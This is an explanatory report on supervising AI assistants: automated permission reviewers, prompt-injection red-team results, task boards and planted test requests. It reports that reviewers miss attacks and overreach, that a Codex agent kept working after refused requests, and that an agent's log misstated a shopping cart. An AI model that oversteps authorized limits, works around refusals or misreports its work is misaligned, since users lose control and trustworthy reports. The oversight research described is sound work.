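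Anthropic ran the second test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and doesn't say who paid for it. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the reviewer improved, but 12% and 7% aren't everyday miss rates, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

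Anthropic commissioned the third test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with the automated reviewer in Codex. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could practice against the current model and its reviewer might do better. Ten repeats of one attack also aren't ten different attacks. If each of the 72 attacks counts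 as one test, a perfect score is still statistically compatible with about 4% of new attacks of the same kind succeeding.

### Instructions that leave the limits open

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the reviewer in April on a different kind of problem, using 128 prompts they wrote about managing software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent should change, how much damage a mistake could do or how much risk was acceptable. A personal equivalent would be "clear out my old newsletters", which leaves unclear how old the newsletters must be and whether one containing a receipt counts.

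The agent carried out 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project folder, which the fixed rules allow. Among the 160 that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the harmless ones. Auto mode did worst on cleanup tasks, where it missed 92.9% of unauthorized actions.

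Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. They also had to decide what each vague request authorized, and sensible people could disagree with some of those decisions. The study didn't test a person answering the same requests, who might have missed many of the same actions. Still, people often give assistants vague instructions, so this weakness is more relevant to a personal assistant than a low miss rate on obvious attacks.

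Anthropic had found a similar problem in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but concluded that the user had agreed to it. In Anthropic's example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history, but the reviewer could take it as permission. Similarly, asking an assistant to "sort out dinner with Anna" doesn't authorize it to pay a deposit of $50 a head.

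Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the study directly, but it has since made the reviewer's rules more specific. By November, the reviewer was supposed to block the deletion of anything important that Claude hadn't created and the user hadn't named, as well as some deletions whose exact target it couldn't determine. These rules address the kind of overreach Ji and colleagues tested, so the current version may do better than 81%. But ordinary edits inside the project folder still skip the reviewer, so one of the gaps they found remains.

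### Whether a better catch rate justifies removing the person

The argument for removing the person is that an automated reviewer that catches most dangerous commands is better than people who approve almost everything. Willison accepts this but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. He also doubts that any version could catch a malicious program that poses as an ordinary setup step. He would rather limit what agents can reach.

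Anthropic claims less for auto mode than its headline figures suggest. It calls the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. For the general apps, it advises users to watch closely, or switch back to Manual, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

The choice therefore depends on how carefully the user reads. The earlier estimate for the example user assumed eight harmful actions a year among the messages, purchases and deletions. The same eight can serve to compare the user with the reviewer:

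| Who checks the action | Harmful actions caught, out of 8 a year |
|---|---|
| Inattentive user | 1.1 |
| Reviewer that misses 70.3%, as on the vague instructions | 2.4 |
| Alert user with fuller requests | 6.1 |
| Reviewer that misses 17%, as on Anthropic's 52 cases | 6.6 |

The reviewer does better than an inattentive user at either miss rate. Whether it also does better than an alert user depends on which rate is more accurate, and both come from programming. Someone who approves requests without reading them would benefit from switching to the reviewer, but someone who carefully reads eight requests a day has little reason to switch.

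The programming figures may also overstate how well the reviewer would work for a personal assistant, because many dangerous commands are dangerous whoever runs them. WorkOS, a company that sells access-control software, argues that a classifier can recognize danger in a command that deletes files but not in a request to an outside service. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the distinction makes sense for a personal assistant. A reviewer can't tell from an order for a $60 scarf whether the user's sister will love it or already owns it.

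Suppose the user writes, "Order Anna a birthday present for about $60." The assistant takes her address from an old email and overlooks a newer one saying she has moved. The reviewer can check the price against the budget, but it can't tell that the address is out of date because it receives only the user's sentence and the proposed order, not the emails. The user would probably notice the mistake at once. Giving the reviewer the emails would help, but it would also expose the reviewer to any instructions planted in them. When Anthropic tried including tool results and the agent's explanations, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that overstepped.

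A reviewer can be useful when the user has stated a limit or when a general rule covers the case. One of Claude Code's current rules blocks messages that contain sensitive details the user hasn't authorized for that recipient. A similar rule in Grok Bot might have kept Mac's bank balances out of his company's Slack. But no rule can cover a preference that nobody has written down, such as not wanting to lend money to a particular friend.

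Even a harmless-looking action can go against a user's wishes. Xataka's *Claude Code guardaba tu correo para saber quién eres* reported in November that Claude Code had given users' email addresses to websites without asking, including the US financial regulator's public database. The address helped the agent get access, so it was arguably doing its job, but some users objected and Anthropic apologized. Claude Code now asks before sending the address, although programs it writes could still include it. Xataka doesn't say which permission mode the users had chosen, so the incident isn't evidence that the reviewer failed, but it does show that a sensible rule about personal data may be added only after people complain.

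Auto mode also encourages Claude Code to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves time when the user can test the finished program. But when an assistant is buying a present for the user's friend, asking what the friend likes may help more than any check on the final order.

### What the example user can hand over

The reviewer is most useful for actions that the example user wasn't confirming anyway.

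| Group | Actions a day | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 40 | Fixed rules, with the reviewer checking web requests | Most reads change nothing, but a web request can carry private data out |
| Drafts and private calendar edits | 12 | The reviewer | It may stop a bulk change that the user would otherwise find out about afterwards |
| Messages to other people | 6 | The user, except perhaps for routine replies | A wrong tone or recipient may not look dangerous to a reviewer |
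| Purchases and deletions | 2 | The user | They depend on the user's wishes or may be hard to reverse |

The user loses almost nothing by handing over the 12 drafts and edits. At Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would wrongly block about 18 of them a year. At the 31.9% that Ji and colleagues measured, it would block about four a day, which could annoy the user even though the assistant can often find another way. The assistant should still ask the user about edits to medication reminders, because a change from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. looks ordinary without the prescription to check it against.

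Some of the 6 messages, such as "See you Thursday", could also go to the reviewer once the user has seen the assistant handle similar ones well. If 2 of the 6 are like this, handing them over saves about a minute a day, or six hours a year, and leaves the user 6 requests in total to read. The user should still read the other messages personally.

Tool permissions in Claude's general apps can't make that distinction, because the user sets one permission for the whole email tool. Setting it to "Needs approval" in Auto mode would give the reviewer every message, including those to clients. The example user should therefore choose "Always ask" for sending email and keep all 6. The reviewer then won't check those emails, since the user's answer replaces its check. A better design would have the reviewer check each email first and include any concerns in the confirmation request.

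With these apps, the user could arrange the rest as follows:

- Set tools for drafts and private calendar edits to "Needs approval", so that the reviewer checks them.
- Set tools for invitations, purchases and deletions to "Always ask". If one calendar tool both edits entries and notifies guests, it belongs here too, at the price of some extra requests.
- Block any tool the assistant should never use.

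"Always ask" was still rolling out in November, so a user who doesn't have it yet should stay in Manual mode. The setting covers only the tool the user picks, so the user still has to sign the assistant's browser out of the mailbox. A scheduled task may wait for the user's answer or finish without the tool, so an email planned for 7 a.m. may not go out if the user is still asleep.

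## Running the work on a shared task board

An email planned for 7 a.m. may wait hours for the user's approval, and in a chat, newer messages soon push the request out of view. A task board gives each piece of work its own card. The card records what the user asked for, who is working on it, what it is waiting for and the result, so a user who has been away for a weekend can catch up.

Catching up on a task can be hard. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise three tasks at once, each in a separate session. Four of them found it easy to return to a task, and one of them credited the agent's summaries. Two found it difficult, and one of them said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back." Two others asked for an overview of every task's status, which is roughly what a board provides.

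A card makes sense for work that has several steps, waits for someone or continues after the user has left. Suppose the example user starts three such tasks a day (another invented figure). A question like "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" doesn't need a card, because the assistant can answer it in seconds. The software can list the 12 daily drafts and private calendar edits on one daily card, with an undo button beside each. At five seconds an entry, the user can read the list in a minute.

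### How a card waits for an answer

Hunt and colleagues describe the Agent Board, part of their company's harness. Each task has a few short fields that the software acts on: an identifier, a topic, a priority, a status and the agents assigned to it. A free-text field holds the brief, the reason for any wait and the results so far. The software also records who has written to the task and when it last changed. The board has a column for each status: planned, waiting, in progress, done and failed.

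Agents and people change the board by posting, which creates a task or replaces an existing one. An agent can also watch a task, a topic or the whole board, and the next matching post by someone else triggers a message to that agent. When an assistant needs the user's answer, it goes like this:

1. The assistant creates a card with the status "waiting" and assigns it to no agent. It writes for someone who hasn't read the conversation, explaining what it has decided, what is blocked and which answer would unblock it.
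2. It watches the card and ends its turn. No program has to keep running for it in the meantime.
3. The user writes an answer on the card or moves it to another column.
4. The software notices the post and starts a new turn for the assistant, with a message naming the card and its new status.
5. The assistant reads the card and continues.

An approval on a task card shouldn't be enough to send a payment or an email, because the assistant can write on the card too. Those actions still have to go through the confirmation step.

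Because a post replaces the whole task, one change can erase another. If the user adds "Leo is allergic to nuts" to a card while the assistant is working from an older copy, the assistant's next update removes the warning, and the Agent Board doesn't detect the loss. Comments are safer because they add to a card without replacing anything. According to Nous Research's *Kanban*, the task board in the program Hermes Agent has comments, and an agent that starts or resumes a card receives the whole thread.

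The assistant also depends on what it wrote on the card before it stopped. Hunt and colleagues tested this with a small model partway through moving a set of database tables. When it resumed, it had to answer four questions about the job. After 200 tables, it succeeded in all 20 runs if it could reread its full history, but in only one of 20 if it had just a note whose contents it had chosen itself. In most of the failures, the note left out how many tables it had finished. When the instructions listed the four facts to include, it succeeded with the note in all 20 runs.

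A card should therefore have fixed headings, such as "finished so far", "next step", "waiting for" and "limits the user has set". An instruction like Yue's would at least have survived compaction if it had been written under the last heading.

### What waiting costs

An assistant without a board can wait for a job to finish by checking on it repeatedly, but each check calls the model. Hunt and colleagues compared several ways of waiting in a simulation, with a small model and a job that took between 10 minutes and 24 hours. They counted tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers usually charge for.

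| How the agent waits | 10-minute job | 1-hour job | 24-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every 15 minutes and keeps its whole history | 273 | 925 | 152,025 |
| Checks every 15 minutes and sees only the current status | 198 | 626 | 11,881 |
| A simple script calls the agent when the job ends | 203 | 204 | 212 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 923 |

The board uses about 920 tokens however long the wait is, because the agent writes a note, stops, and restarts once. Repeated checking uses more tokens as the wait gets longer, because the agent rereads all its earlier checks each time, and a 24-hour wait involves about 96 checks. Checking uses fewer tokens than the board for a 10-minute job and about the same number for a one-hour job.

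The script is cheaper than the board throughout. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the reason to have a board isn't to make waiting cheaper. A script works well when the assistant is waiting for one event that ordinary software can recognize, such as a download finishing. A board gives the user a record to read and lets the assistant describe in ordinary words what it is waiting for, such as "a reply from the venue, or a sign that it is closed that week".

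On the Agent Board, a language model called the Board Keeper matches such descriptions to events. In a simulated test with 250 events that should each have woken an agent, it missed nine (3.6%) and never woke the wrong agent. A simple keyword search missed more than half. The test was easy, with at most seven waiting tasks on each board, so the Board Keeper might miss more on a crowded one.

A missed event is worse than a false alarm because the card waits indefinitely. If each of the example user's three daily cards waited once for an outside event, a 3.6% miss rate would leave about 39 cards a year waiting this way. Every waiting card should therefore have a date on which the software wakes the assistant anyway. The user's own answers aren't missed in this way, because the software matches a post on a watched card exactly, without relying on the Board Keeper's judgment.

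### Answering requests in batches

A card can stay on the board for seconds or days, so the assistant can let questions collect until the user has time for them. In *I Called Them Suggestions*, Nordström describes a year with an assistant he built to work this way. Each morning it gives him a list of overnight emails, draft replies and pending tasks, and he approves, rejects or edits each suggestion. The drafts open in his usual text editor, so he can easily rewrite a reply before approving it. This is one developer's account of his own tool, but two participants in the Magentic-UI study also preferred several questions in one interruption to questions spread over time.

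If 2 of the example user's 8 daily requests are urgent and the other 6 wait for a review session at noon or in the evening, the user is interrupted four times a day instead of eight, but still has just as much to read. Seeing related requests together can also help the user notice a clash, such as two dinner bookings for the same evening.

Answering requests in batches delays the work. A client whose email arrives at 1 p.m. may not get a reply until the evening, so each card should show when the assistant needs the answer. Batching also makes it tempting to add an "approve all" button, which would let the user approve six requests with one careless click. The user should answer each request separately, starting with purchases and deletions in case their attention fades before the end of the list.

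### Who may move a card

The columns are of little use to the user unless it is clear who can move a card from one to the next. Replit, a service whose agent builds software, describes its four columns in *How the task board works*. "Drafts" holds plans, "Active" holds work in progress, "Ready" holds finished work for the user to review, and "Done" holds work the user has accepted. Hermes Agent and the Agent Board give agents more freedom than Replit does.

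| Step | Replit | Hermes Agent | Agent Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting planned work | The user accepts the plan | The software starts an agent on any card that is ready | Any agent can do it |
| Reporting the work as finished | The card moves to "Ready" | The agent marks the card done or asks for a review | Any agent can do it, or the software does when a delegated agent stops |
| Accepting the result | The user applies the changes | An agent reviews it by default, but the owner can reserve reviews for people | No fixed rule |
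| Keeping old cards | In "Done", with archived and canceled ones | In a lasting database | They leave the board after a day |

Replit's division suits a personal assistant best, because the user decides both when work starts and whether to accept the result. The user can give up either decision for a single task by choosing to have the plan accepted or the result applied automatically. Replit doesn't save that choice as a setting, which is sensible because the user can't forget to turn it off.

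Replit's agent works on a separate copy of the project, so the user can discard anything in "Ready" without affecting the original. Messages and purchases can't be made on a separate copy, so the work in "Ready" can only be a draft or a filled shopping cart, and the assistant has to wait for the user's approval before sending or paying.

On Hermes Agent's board, users can drag cards between columns, and the software asks them to confirm before it marks a card done. But agents have a tool that marks their own cards done. Reserving reviews for people doesn't remove that tool, and it affects only the cards that agents submit for review. By default, the software takes rough ideas from the first column, splits them into tasks and assigns them to agents without waiting for the user to approve a plan. Users can switch this off.

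When the assistant starts work on new cards automatically, anyone who can add a card can give the assistant instructions. Nous Research warns that if the owner opens the board's web page to the network, an attacker who reaches it can read the cards and create new ones. The owner should therefore restrict who can write on the board as strictly as who can message the assistant. If a teenager's friend can add cards to a shared family board, that friend can instruct the assistant, as anyone could in an open group chat.

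### Reviewing the plan before work starts

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure whether their changes help. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and carried it out step by step. There were four groups of about 60 people. One group only watched, another could edit the plan, a third could correct the agent's actions as it worked, and a fourth could do both.

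The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Only watched | Edited the plan | Corrected actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

On average, user involvement made no statistically reliable difference, but it helped when the agent had made a mistake that users could fix. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the software could carry out only one action per step. Some users split the step in two, which made success possible. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so it helped to correct the agent's actions but not to edit the plan.

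In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and users' edits made it worse. Across the six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. It also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

People also had trouble recognizing a bad plan. In the three tasks with flawed plans, no more than 27% of any group judged correctly whether the plan would work. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Of 717 tasks with the highest-quality plans, 235 still had the wrong outcome, about half of them because the agent filled in a wrong detail. Approving a plan therefore can't replace confirming the payments and messages that result from it.

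The model is old, and a current assistant would probably write better plans and make fewer mistakes. The study also required exactly one action per step, and without that rule users wouldn't have had to split any steps. But a plausible plan is still easy to approve, and better writing could make its flaws harder to see.

Mozannar and colleagues report better results, but with simulated users. Their system, Magentic-UI, shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language and starts only after the user accepts it. They tested it on 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations, with a second language model playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 51.9% with a simulated user that had a person's written solution to each question, and 42.6% with one that lacked the solution but ran on a stronger model.

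Only part of this gain comes from plan review, because the simulated users could also help during the task. The one with the solutions supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, and few real users have a written solution to the task they are delegating. Still, knowing more about the task helped more than being a stronger model. This fits the behavior of the 12 human participants, seven of whom edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed when the agent ignored their changes.

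The user should concentrate on what the assistant can't know: dates, people, budget, and personal preferences. Reordering the assistant's steps is less likely to help and may do harm. After an edit, the software should show the revised plan with the changes marked, so the user can see whether the assistant understood them. It shouldn't then ask the user to approve each of those changes separately, which three participants found excessive.

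### Cards marked "done" too early

The main weakness of a board is that a card can show a task as done when the work has failed. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 real tasks that agents in their own workspace had delegated to other agents, mostly turning source files into a PDF. Thirteen ended normally, two stopped because of a server error and one because of a formatting error. The board showed all three failures as done. One agent had failed at its first call to the model, but its card looked the same as that of an agent that had completed 31 calls.

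The misleading "done" labels came from Corvic's software rather than from false reports by the agents. The software marks a delegated task done when its agent stops for any reason, so the label shows only that work has stopped. Sixteen tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the fault would mislead a user every time a delegated agent crashed. A card can also stay "in progress" forever if the software fails to detect that its agent has crashed.

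Hermes Agent handles crashes better. If an agent stops without completing its card or asking for help, the software tries again. After three such stops in a row, it marks the card blocked. For jobs longer than four hours, it also takes the card back from an agent that has shown no activity for an hour. But these checks can't detect an agent that does the wrong thing and reports success.

An assistant that writes its own status can make that mistake. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues using Magentic-UI, a participant asked for a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website contained only two. In their studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A neat list of completed steps on a card could reassure a user in the same way.

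Software can check some results without relying on the agent, but it can't check others, such as whether a birthday party has the right guests. Hermes Agent can block a programming task from being completed until the required tests have passed, and it keeps a card open if a file the agent promised to deliver is missing. It can also have a second model compare the result with the card's description, but if that model can't be reached, the agent may complete the card anyway.

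### Four rules for the board

Only the user should close a card. The assistant can move it as far as "Ready" to report that the work is finished. Checking three cards a day at a minute each adds about 18 hours a year, and those 3 minutes a day are substantial next to the 4 spent on confirmation. A user who finds that too much should keep cards for important work and let the assistant handle small jobs without them. Letting the assistant close its own cards would save the same time, but the user could no longer rely on the last column to show finished work.

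Every card in "Ready" should have evidence attached that the assistant didn't write. This could be the restaurant's confirmation email for a booking, the shop's receipt for a purchase, or the mail service's record of who received a message. Nous Research suggests that agents also note what they changed, how they checked it, what might help if the task has to be retried and which risks remain. The user can use these notes to decide where to look, but they are still the agent's own account.

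The user should also limit how much work is open at once. Mozannar and colleagues consider the main limit on running tasks in parallel to be people's ability to oversee several agents. Replit caps the number of active tasks and queues the rest, but for a personal assistant the number of cards waiting for review matters more. With three new cards a day, a limit of five in "Ready" would let the example user skip one day of reviews. Once the limit was reached, the assistant would start no new card until the user closed one, except for urgent work the user starts by hand.

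On the Agent Board, a task that fails on Friday evening can be gone by Monday morning, before the user has seen it. So the example user should keep closed cards for as long as they keep the gate's log, and clearly label the ones that failed or were canceled.

### One birthday party, from draft to closed card

Suppose the example user writes, "Plan Mia's seventh birthday for Saturday, December 12, from 2 to 5. Twelve children, $300 at most." The assistant creates a card, and the user's words stay at the top, where the assistant can't change them.

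| Column | What happens | Who moves the card on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The assistant plans to compare venues, book one, invite the children and order a cake. The user will bake the cake, so they remove that step. They add that there are two Leos in the class, both invited, and that Leo K. is allergic to nuts. | The user |
| Active | The assistant compares venues and drafts an invitation. | The assistant |
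| Waiting for the user | The card asks which of three venues to book and whether brothers and sisters can come. The user answers both questions that evening. | The user |
| Active | The gate asks about the $60 deposit and then about one email to all the families. The user approves both. | The assistant |
| Waiting for others | The families reply. The software will wake the assistant on December 4 even if it has missed a reply. | The software |
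| Ready | The assistant reports that it has booked the venue and invited twelve children. It attaches the venue's confirmation, the receipt and the mail service's list of recipients. | The user |

The list of recipients has only eleven addresses because the assistant treated the two Leos as one child, the same mistake Muse made with Shalini Dinesh's guest list. The plan named both boys, and the confirmation request for the email showed the same eleven addresses, but the user approved it without counting them. Comparing the assistant's "twelve children" with the mail service's list makes the mistake easy to see.

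The user moves the card back to "Active" with the comment "Leo K. has no invitation." The assistant finds his parents' address and drafts a second email, which the user approves. The card returns to "Ready" with the new record attached. The user leaves it there until the day after the party, checks the venue's final bill against the $300 limit and closes the card.

The user spends seven and a half minutes on the party if reviewing the plan takes two minutes, answering the questions takes one, the three confirmations take a minute and a half in total, and the two reviews take three minutes in total. Skipping the first review would have saved two minutes, but Leo K. would not have received an invitation.

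## Testing the arrangement and changing permissions over time

The example user noticed Leo K.'s missing invitation only after approving the email that left him out. Other controls can also fail unnoticed. If an update breaks the sender list, for example, the user may not find out until the assistant answers a stranger. The controls are therefore worth testing about once a month.

### A monthly check

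| Test | What should happen | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Message the assistant from an unapproved account | No reply, or only a pairing code | The assistant answers, or its log shows that it opened the calendar |
| Mix a few harmless wrong requests in with the real ones | The user refuses or corrects them | The user approves one |
| Compare five closed cards with the mailbox, calendar and bank statement | Every result matches its card | A card says "booked" but the restaurant never confirmed |
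| Send the stop command during a harmless task | The log shows no further actions until the user restarts the assistant | The assistant replies "Stopped" and keeps working, or a timer restarts it |

The account test covers only incoming messages. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that an agent with a messaging tool can, by default, send messages across conversations and chat services. The user can test this by asking the assistant to post "test" in a chat it has no reason to use. If the message arrives, the assistant can reach more places than it needs.

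The user should also compare records in the other direction, from the bank statement and sent mail back to the gate's log. A payment missing from the log is the most serious finding, because it suggests the assistant can get around the gate, perhaps through a signed-in browser.

It also helps to review what an assistant does after a request is refused. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set. Similarly, an assistant that isn't allowed to email a client might send the same text through a chat app.

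Every few months, the user can disconnect one account and ask the assistant to read from it. If the assistant can still quote last week's emails, it has kept a copy. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act inside people's accounts, argues that revoking access should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work and, where the rules require it, lead to the deletion of data.

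The monthly check takes about 20 minutes, based on estimates of 3 minutes for the account test, 2 minutes for each card, 5 minutes for the stop command and half a minute for each of five planted requests.

### What planted requests can show

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in their agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff. It compares this to medical laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

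For a personal assistant, the gate is the best place to run this test. At a random moment, the gate could change one detail of a real request, hold the action regardless of the user's answer, and then show the correct version. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers similarly changed only the text they saw.

If the software can't do this, the user can schedule a few test emails weeks ahead, each addressed to "Anna" at a spare mailbox the user owns. Approving one does no harm. But the wrong address is the only clue in each, so they mainly test whether the user reads the recipient line.

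A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If the user misses a share *m* of such requests, the chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − *m*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

In a test with 20 wrong requests, a user who misses 14% of them on average would still catch them all about 5% of the time. After a perfect score, the user's miss rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of wrong requests gives a quick approximation, in this case 3/20, or 15%.

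| Planted requests, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as | Time needed at five a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1 month |
| 20 | 14% | 4 months |
| 60 | 5% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 5 years |

If the user misses one of 20 planted requests, the limit rises to about 22%. The calculation assumes that planted requests are as hard to spot as real mistakes and that the user's attention stays the same. Users who know that some requests are tests will probably read more closely, which inflates the score but is also a benefit.

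Testing a user with five wrong requests a month is enough to reveal serious inattention. A user who catches only 13.6% of wrong requests, as Anthropic's testers did, has about a 2% chance of catching three or more out of five. A user who catches 75.8%, as participants did with the fuller requests Hossain and colleagues tested, has about a 10% chance of catching fewer than three. A score below three is therefore a good reason to cut the number of requests or make them clearer, though it can also be bad luck.

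### Reading an approval rate

The approval rate takes less effort to obtain than planting requests because the log already provides it, but a high rate, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, can mean either that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them. The example user answers 2,920 requests a year, of which an assumed eight are harmful. They would approve 99.7% if they refused exactly those eight and 100% if they approved everything without reading it, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart.

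People who review an assistant's drafts carefully may still approve its requests without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact figure may not apply more widely.

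The time a user takes to answer a request helps show whether they read it. The same researchers excluded 251 responses from their own study because participants had finished too quickly. Half of the people who saw Hossain and colleagues' fuller requests took more than 33 seconds, so a user who approves a long request two seconds after opening it almost certainly hasn't read it. A slow answer is weak evidence of reading, since the user may have been doing something else. A better layout, like the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, can also make answers faster.

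Edits are better evidence of attention, because a user who corrects a date in a draft must have read at least that part. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. That figure can't be compared directly with the 97%, which counts permission requests, but people evidently have many objections they don't raise when approving an action.

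To identify approvals that were mistakes, the user can mark the log entry whenever they have to return a purchase, send a correction or apologize. At the monthly check, they can also reread ten approved requests and ask whether they would approve them again.

| What the log shows, besides a high approval rate | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time to read, some edits, few regrets | The proposals are good and the user reads them | Consider a standing permission for the most routine ones |
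| Answers within seconds, no edits, several regrets | The user isn't reading | Ask less often and make the requests clearer |
| Answers within seconds, no edits, no regrets | Either the requests are easy or the user hasn't noticed the mistakes | Use planted requests to find out |

### What practitioners report about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?* gives some idea of how common unread requests are. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

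Of the 107 respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. About a third skimmed requests, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

Participants also checked some requests more carefully than others. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access. Yet 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, though a personal assistant can hardly work without such access.

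The respondents are professionals describing their work with coding agents, and many came through the researchers' contacts or online communities. People tend to overestimate their own care, so the true share who skim may be higher. The survey also supports keeping an independent record, since 62.6% of all 115 respondents had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, and 57.9% of the 107 wanted lasting logs.

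### Permissions learned from past choices

Software could learn from a user's earlier answers instead of asking or following fixed rules. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 205 people in the United States. On a website, participants trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. They could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

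Almost everyone (95.1%) chose "always share" at least once. The proportion who did so was 82.8% in the questions without errors and 74.4% in the five with errors, which included unneeded data. Part of this drop may be because people had fewer chances to choose it in the questions with errors. But the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% despite the fewer chances, so the errors do seem to have made people more cautious.

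But participants still shared a piece of data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it.

People's choices also depended on the subject. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data and 22.2% of financial data. Within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving the calendar but 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. A single permission for "travel" would therefore be too broad for many people.

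The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. When limited to predictions made with high confidence, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the other three quarters.

The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds. The test left out the one-time answers, about half of the total, which probably included the cases people found hardest to decide in advance. Of the remaining answers, 69% were "always share", so a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. With all of them, it would still have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share.

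Learned permissions could also give attackers a new target. In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, Brian Sathianathan, Iterate.ai's technology chief, warns that instructions planted in a document could gradually change which data the software classes as necessary.

Users may approve requests out of habit, so software should not rely on approvals alone to learn when to ask. *Hedwig* (2026), a prototype coding agent, also learns from its user's edits and rejections. This is a better basis, but its developers have not yet tested the agent with users. For now, software could reasonably use past answers to suggest a standing permission, but the user should decide whether to grant it.

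### More automatic approval, more interruptions

People give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it, even when the software doesn't learn. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

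Instead of approving actions in advance, these users seem to step in when something looks wrong. The figures don't show that this is safer, or that experience causes the change. People who dislike working this way may give up long before 750 sessions, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. *SWE-chat* found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, which is closer to Anthropic's figure for newcomers.

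A programmer can interrupt an agent and restore the old code. The example user can do much the same with the 12 daily drafts and calendar edits, but once the assistant has sent an email, it is too late to interrupt. More experience is therefore a weak reason to drop confirmation for the whole group of 8 messages, purchases and deletions.

### Granting, narrowing and ending a standing permission

People can easily grant a standing permission without much thought. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Users in Yan's experiment, who had to write rules in advance, were much more reluctant, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. Their caution made sense because their rules covered broad categories, such as everything that spends money, and narrower permissions are easier to grant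 safely.

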